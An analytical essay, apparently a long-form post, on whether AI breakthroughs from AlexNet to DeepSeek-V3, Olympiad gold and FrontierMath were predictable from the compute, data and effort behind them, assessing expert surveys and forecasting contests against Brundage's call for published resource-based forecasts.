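The leading companies already have most of the missing figures, so their forecasts help show how much disclosure would achieve. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described two predictions based on smaller models. It predicted GPT-4's final loss using models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute, and the model's performance on a subset of programming problems using models trained with at least 1,000 times less. Both predictions were accurate, though OpenAI added that some abilities remained hard to predict. In the same report, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training compute and data, citing competition and safety.

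OpenAI could therefore fill in part of Brundage's table for its own next model. The large companies presumably still make such forecasts privately, probably with better methods, since a company about to pay for a huge training run wants to know what it will get. But the published examples are narrower than a full model, because they predict the result of a run whose method and data the company has already chosen, not what methods the field will have in three years.

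LEAP offers indirect evidence about whether AI companies have reliable private models of longer-term progress. The heads of leading AI companies have predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029, much earlier than most of LEAP's panel. If reliable private models supported those dates, the companies' technical staff might be expected to forecast faster progress than academics do. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic difference between industry professionals and other experts. This is weak evidence, because the staff on the panel may not see the relevant forecasts or may feel unable to use confidential information. Kokotajlo reports that some company researchers he respects expect automated AI research sooner than he does, and say so in private too.

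### Limits that would remain

Even if companies disclosed complete records, forecasters might not be able to tell how much effort, data and hardware each contributed, because all three have grown together. A company can vary them separately in small experiments, but it can't afford to train its largest model dozens of times.

New methods can also change how performance depends on inputs. Epoch AI gives reasoning models as an example. Older systems already used some inference compute, and researchers had expected that systems would need to use it better. Reinforcement learning then made its use far more effective and produced breakthroughs on several benchmarks. A forecaster could have predicted the general direction, but not when the improvement would come or how large it would be.

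Finally, a forecast with a range is difficult to check. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% probability to events that happen 60% of the time. An ordinary statistical test would need about 170 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the error. At its current rate of ten questions a year, the State of AI Report would take 17 years to reach that number. LEAP can collect answers much faster, but many of its questions depend on one another. If a single new method makes AI progress faster than the panel expected, dozens of forecasts will fail together and provide little more evidence than one failure would.

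## Do breakthroughs look more surprising than they are?

Brundage argues for regular forecasts partly because breakthroughs look more surprising than they should without them. We can check this claim, but first we have to decide what a result must beat to count as surprising. It could be what experts expected, the trend in earlier results, or what a forecaster would have predicted from the resources used to produce it.

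In an invented example, experts expect the best score on a test to reach 30% next year, and extrapolating from past records gives 45%. There is also a published model that relates scores to compute, data and effort. When the winning team reveals what resources it used, the model predicts 60% for them. The team scored 62%, which is 32 points above the experts' forecast, 17 above the trend and 2 above the model's prediction.

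Only the 2-point gap is surprising in Brundage's sense. The 15 points between the trend and the model come from resources that nobody expected the team to have, so we learn more from them about money or ambition than about AI. A result can also be surprising in this sense without setting a record. For example, no model would have predicted that a student could match last year's best score using a laptop.

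The forecaster has to publish the model before the result is known. Otherwise, they could adjust it to fit. In most of the famous cases nobody did this, so the comparison with inputs relies on later estimates.

### Chess and image recognition

AI Impacts measures a sudden jump by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, so a four-year jump is a result that arrives four years ahead of the trend. The group mainly looks for jumps of ten years or more.

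AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no large jumps in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. The largest, in 2008, was equal to four years of progress at the earlier rate. The ratings come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other on standard hardware. In 2008 the association moved some programs to a faster computer with eight times the memory, just as a strong new program, Rybka 3, joined the list.

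Two other rating lists, whose hardware hadn't changed, also jumped when Rybka 3 appeared, but by roughly 120 points less than the Swedish list. The average program on the Swedish list gained about 120 points at that time, so that is a fair estimate of how much the new machines added. The rest of the jump came from better software. Few cases can be corrected this cleanly, because a second set of results at constant hardware is rarely available.

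AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, is harder to assess because the competition had run only twice before. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* calculates the jump on three scales.

| Scale | Best in 2010 | Best in 2011 | AlexNet, 2012 | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 28.2% | 25.8% | 16.4% | 3 |
| Logarithm (base 2) of 1/error | 1.83 | 1.95 | 2.61 | 4 |
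| 1/error | 3.5 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 6 |

On the first scale, the error had fallen by 2.4 percentage points in a year. AlexNet lowered it by another 9.4, about four years of progress at that rate, so it came about three years early. AI Impacts considers the other two scales more plausible, since halving an error rate of 2% is probably harder than going from 50% to 49%. But all three trends rest on a single yearly change, which isn't enough to tell how much progress normally varies. A forecaster in 2011 could have extended the trend but had no basis for putting a range around the forecast.

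AlexNet's inputs don't explain the jump either. Its designers trained it on two consumer graphics cards in under a week, and their rivals had error rates of at least 25% with the same labelled images. The images still mattered. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, recalls that before it "people did not believe in data", according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. A model fitted to the other entries would have predicted an error rate near 25% for anyone with that data and modest hardware. AlexNet was surprising in Brundage's sense because its method made much better use of the same resources.

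### Fifty per cent on MATH, three years early

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group, which had helped create the MATH benchmark of competition problems, started a forecasting contest on four benchmarks. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave probability distributions for the best score on each benchmark in June of each year from 2022 to 2025, and each question had a $5,000 prize pool. Steinhardt (2022) reports the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*.

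| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2, recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10, recognising deliberately altered images | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The best MATH score at the start was 6.9%. Steinhardt had thought the crowd's forecast for 2025, just over 50%, was too aggressive, but Google reached that level in 2022. Google published the result on the day the forecasts resolved, so the forecasts would have looked much more accurate if the deadline had been one day earlier.

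Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range they could enter, and Eli Lifland, who took part, thought a wider range might have included the actual MMLU score. It would very probably still have missed the MATH score. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a well-regarded forecasting group, about $2,500 for a 2026 forecast without that limit. The group gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed 50.3% even by then.

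The result looks less surprising given how Google got it. Its model, Minerva, was a version of PaLM trained further on scientific and mathematical text. PaLM itself scored 8.8% on MATH, below the forecast, although its training had used far more compute than GPT-3's. Minerva scored 33.6% with one answer per problem, and 50.3% when it answered each problem many times and Google graded only the most common answer. Of the 41.5 points gained over PaLM, about 25 came from the additional training and prompting and 17 from more inference compute.

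A forecaster in 2021 could have foreseen that somebody would train a large model on mathematics, since this was an obvious thing to try and little work had gone into the benchmark. The effect would have been harder to estimate, because nobody had measured it. Researchers published the voting method only in early 2022. The forecasters' clearest mistake was being so confident with so little data. A reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that only a couple of models had results on MATH at the time, and that scores on an earlier language benchmark, LAMBADA, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. Jumps on other new benchmarks would have justified a much wider range, even without a theory of how models learn mathematics.

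The surprise also faded quickly once forecasters had a recent result to start from. In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, both close to his median, according to *AI forecasting two years in*.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Forecasters made a similar mistake about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters predicted when AI would win a gold medal. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave this outcome a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%. For the result on MATH, the figures were 9.3% and 21.4%.

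In 2022, forecasters had no trend to extrapolate, because no AI system had come close to a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They had a trend by July 2024, when Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of gold, although they took up to three days on some problems. Anyone who revised their forecast then should have expected gold the following year. The companies haven't disclosed the compute behind the 2025 results, so outsiders can't say whether the systems did better than their inputs would have predicted.

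Superforecasters and experts in the same tournament overestimated progress on climate technology, so the superforecasters weren't cautious about all technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

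Across the 38 questions with known answers, individual participants also failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. This supports Brundage's view that a naive model is often better than intuition, but the Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. For the AI benchmarks, assuming no change would have produced very poor forecasts.

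### DeepSeek and the price of a model

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. People were astonished that a little-known company could match leading American models for what seemed very little money.

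Most of that sum went into DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 is based. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025) checks the reported cost from the design. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek reported using about 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens to pretrain V3. That comes to 2.66 million GPU-hours, or $5.3 million at $2 an hour. Epoch AI found this entirely plausible and, if anything, expensive for such a design. It estimated that the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 cost another $1 million. This was probably too high, since a later study gives 100,000 GPU-hours for the main stage, which would have cost about $200,000. None of these figures includes staff, failed experiments or the purchase of the chips.

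In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that V3 was on trend. He guessed that the cost of training a model of fixed quality was falling about fourfold a year. V3 came out roughly a year after the leading American models, and he thought it was about a factor of two behind them on the cost curve, so it would normally have been about eight times cheaper to train. He said his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If it cost $30 million, V3 was less than six times cheaper.

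Amodei runs a competitor and wrote the essay to defend restrictions on chip exports to China, so he had reasons to play down the achievement. He also assumes a time gap of a year, which slightly favours his argument. Elsewhere in the essay he puts the gap at seven to ten months, which reduces the expected saving to between 4.5- and 6.3-fold. V3 would still be about on trend.

The conclusion depends more heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which researchers dispute. With a gap of one year, Gundlach's estimate of 2.1-fold a year implies a saving of about 4-fold, and Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year implies 20-fold. The conclusion also depends on which model V3 is compared with. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* says that V3 matched or exceeded Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the compute, and that this "should not be viewed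 as highly unusual". But Meta had released the latest version of that model only five months before V3, and progress of fourfold a year would give a saving of less than twofold in that time. V3 was far ahead of Meta, whose design was simpler and less efficient than the best available, but it was probably close to the trend for the most efficient developers.

Reinforcement learning made R1 possible, and it had no established trend to compare R1 with. Amodei explained that this stage of training was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so several companies could produce similar models at once. OpenAI had shown the approach four months earlier with o1-preview. People who had followed o1 could have expected imitations, though perhaps not so soon or from DeepSeek.

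Part of the public's surprise came from confusing price with cost. R1's price was $2.20 per million output tokens, and o1's was $60, about 27 times as much. Epoch AI attributed most of this gap to OpenAI's profit margins. A forecast of training compute would not have predicted the price gap.

### FrontierMath and cybersecurity

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The first score is on the original 50 problems and the second is on a corrected set of 43, which Epoch AI published after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

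The corrections matter mostly for high scores. Suppose correct answers were marked wrong on 42% of the original Tier 4 problems. A model that scored 5% would then have solved about 9% of the sound problems, a small difference, but no model could have scored above 58%. A forecaster who extended the trend on the original set perfectly would still have been wrong about scores on the corrected set.

We can compare the rise with general progress using the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on that index rose by about 16 points over roughly the same period, from 150 for GPT-5 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which is in line with its usual pace. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, whose slope is 0.21, a 16-point gain would lift a score from 5% to about 60%. Reaching 97.6% would require a slope of about 0.42. Either the problems were unusually similar in difficulty, or mathematics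 improved faster than the general index. Epoch AI reports that Astra leads on maths benchmarks but not on software engineering, which makes the second explanation more likely but doesn't rule out the first.

A forecaster in July 2025 could have expected a fast rise once scores left the bottom of the curve, but had no way to estimate the slope from a few solved problems. OpenAI also hasn't published how much compute it used to train Astra, or how much work went into mathematics.

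Whether a result looks surprising can also depend on which trend we extend. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, was near the trend on a general capability index but above the trend on cybersecurity tasks, which the UK AI Security Institute tracks in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Some of the difference might have been predictable, because Claude models are usually strong at software engineering, which requires many of the same skills as breaking into computer systems. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had also put more effort into these skills. If it had, the result may have been above the trend but no better than that effort would predict.

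### What experts expected in 2016 and in 2022

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when each of 32 tasks would become feasible. The essayist Scott Alexander graded their answers in 2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*. AI had done six tasks earlier than the median forecast, and six were late. Only one result was outside the researchers' 90% range. AI had not yet beaten the best players of the video game Angry Birds, though the researchers had been confident that it would by then. They had predicted that AI would write good high-school history essays in 2023, the same year in which Alexander judged that it had managed to.

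Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022, mostly with different people. This time AI achieved nine tasks before the median forecast date, eight of them earlier than the 90% range, and none on or after that date. AI had already done some of them before the survey. The researchers expected that in 2027 AI would play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, but a program had beaten top professionals in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five more of the milestones, which the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

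Alexander suspects that the 2016 panel was partly lucky. People may answer such questions with a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as six years for something hard but possible, no matter when they are asked. The second panel was surveyed six years after the first, and its dates were a median of three years later, about halfway between giving the same dates and giving the same number of years from the survey. The answers also depended on the wording. In 2016, the median date for machines doing every task better than people was 2061, but it was 2138 when Grace asked about every occupation instead.

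The misses of 2022 look like the surprises Brundage had in mind. OpenAI had finished training the model underlying ChatGPT early that year, so the researchers had misjudged what existing systems could do. Measuring those systems would have helped them more than a theory of progress. The panel also ranked the tasks poorly, and Brundage thought a ranking was useful even without dates. The correlation between the expected and actual order was only about 0.1 to 0.2.

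The 2016 panel's score depends on who judges it. Its median forecast was that AI had a 10% chance of outperforming professional game testers at all Atari games by 2021, and a 50% chance by 2026. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, thought DeepMind's Agent57 had probably shown that this was feasible, because it beat the human baseline on all 57 games in the usual test set. Alexander's list describes the task as beating the best human players and marks it as not done. By Grace's reading, the panel's forecast was several years too late, though only about 20 of the researchers had answered that question.

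Grace also defined "feasible" as something that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do within a year if it chose to, which is very close to attainable performance. Under her definition, the lack of an Angry Birds champion isn't clear evidence that the experts were wrong, since few laboratories have a reason to try. A forecast of attainable performance can be impossible to check when nobody puts in the effort.

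### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

More recent forecasts of benchmark scores have done better. In a survey that asked 421 people to forecast 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, although the best score had been 2% when the survey opened and 24% after OpenAI announced o3. Epoch AI reports that the respondents were much further off on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, and it was $30.4 billion.

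Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, made ten predictions for 2026 about games, planning events, video, game design and mathematics. She thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones. In Planned Obsolescence (2026) she reviews the predictions as of 13 August, with help from two AI models.

| Area | Task at 80% | Task at 20% |
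|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Planning events | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard: not done |
| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game: not done |
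| Mathematics | Solve the Olympiad's hardest problem: done | Write a paper for a top journal or conference: ambiguous |

Several systems scored 42 out of 42 at the 2026 Olympiad. AI agents had also settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions with software-checked proofs or counterexamples. Cotra's readers doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write the paper, but Cotra counts the prediction as beaten "in spirit". In 2016, the median researcher had expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top journals in 2066.

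Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities imply five successes by the end of the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2), or about three by mid-August if successes came at a steady rate. Three are done or probably done, which would be on schedule. Including the disputed mathematics paper makes four, a third faster than expected, so her conclusion depends partly on that case. Cotra also notes that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

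Cotra's predictions about games are closest to Brundage's proposal because they limit effort: the AI had to play without special training for the game and with only a generic harness. In Slay the Spire 2, agents with a harness designed for the game won six of ten runs at the basic difficulty but none of 21 at a higher one, so they would have failed even with help that she had ruled out.

Cotra also judges the Pokémon result by its inputs. Anthropic's Claude Fable finished one version in about 50 hours, not far from what a child might need. She estimates that a child's brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and that the model uses about 4 × 10¹¹ per token. In 50 hours the brain would perform 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, enough for the model to produce 450 million tokens. She thinks the model used much less compute than that, and so learned the game more efficiently. The comparison leaves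 out the training that each had before starting to play.

### Forecasts that promised too much

These cases are mostly underestimates, but early AI researchers often expected progress too soon. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of their predictions to the original sources. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, so his date had moved back 15 years in 11 years. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 59% expected adult human-level intelligence within 50 years.

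Muehlhauser also found that later writers exaggerate this hype. People often quote Simon's statement that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face. *Life* magazine famously quoted Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying this, and the article contained several obvious errors.

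A resource model might have restrained these forecasts, but only if the forecasters had measurements to base it on. Good estimated a cost of roughly $50 million to $5 billion without any data on how performance depended on spending. Some of his contemporaries assumed that a program able to play excellent chess would have captured the core of human thought, but they had no results from several domains to test whether skill in one carries over to others.

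The same lack of data explains some failures in the other direction. The forecasters who underestimated progress on MATH had two or three results to work from, and Simon had almost none. Brundage's overestimates for 2017 came mainly from areas where he relied on optimism instead of a trend. A model can make forecasts less dependent on the forecaster's mood, without systematically making them more or less optimistic.

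### Which surprises a model could have removed

The main objection to Brundage's claim is that almost anything looks predictable afterwards. Published rates of algorithmic progress range from twofold to tenfold a year, so a defender could call V3 on trend whether it had been 4 or 20 times cheaper than its rivals. Forecasters can address this by publishing the relation between inputs and performance first and adding the actual inputs later, as OpenAI did internally when it predicted GPT-4's loss. Otherwise, explaining a breakthrough by its inputs is only a reasonable guess.

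Another objection is that the inputs can jump too. AlphaGo's strength made more sense after people learned how many processors it used, but few outside DeepMind knew that anyone would use that many. The revenue forecasts for 2025 were wrong by almost half in a single year, and revenue pays for much of the compute. A conditional forecast doesn't predict a large investment, but people can watch for signs of one, such as hiring or data centre construction, before any result appears.

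| Result | Surprising given its inputs? | What a model could have offered beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Chess ratings, 2008 | partly, because the new program was better | a correction of about 120 points for faster machines |
| AlexNet, 2012 | yes | at most a wider range |
| AlphaGo, 2015–16 | less than it seemed | a forecast for a well-funded attempt, without a date |
| MATH, 2022 | partly | a much wider range |
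| ChatGPT's milestones, 2022 | probably not | most of the answer, from tests of existing models |
| Olympiad gold, 2025 | unknown | little in 2022, a good forecast after July 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | probably not | the approximate cost |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, 2026 | unknown | a rapid rise, but not how rapid |

Brundage's claim holds best where people hadn't looked at how capable existing models were or how fast costs were already falling. It is weakest for new methods. No relation fitted to the 2010 and 2011 ImageNet entries would have predicted AlexNet, and no study of pre-training would have shown what reinforcement learning could add, because each new method changed the relation between inputs and performance.

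Forecasters can still allow for such changes without knowing what they will be. The chess ratings contain one four-year jump in 34 years, while image recognition had a jump of three to six years in the competition's third year. With a few dozen histories like these, a forecaster could estimate how often such jumps occur and raise the upper end of each forecast range to allow for them. This adjustment could have helped LEAP's experts, whose forecasts for a programming benchmark and for time horizons were soon out of date or nearly so, though it would have made their forecasts somewhat less precise in ordinary years.
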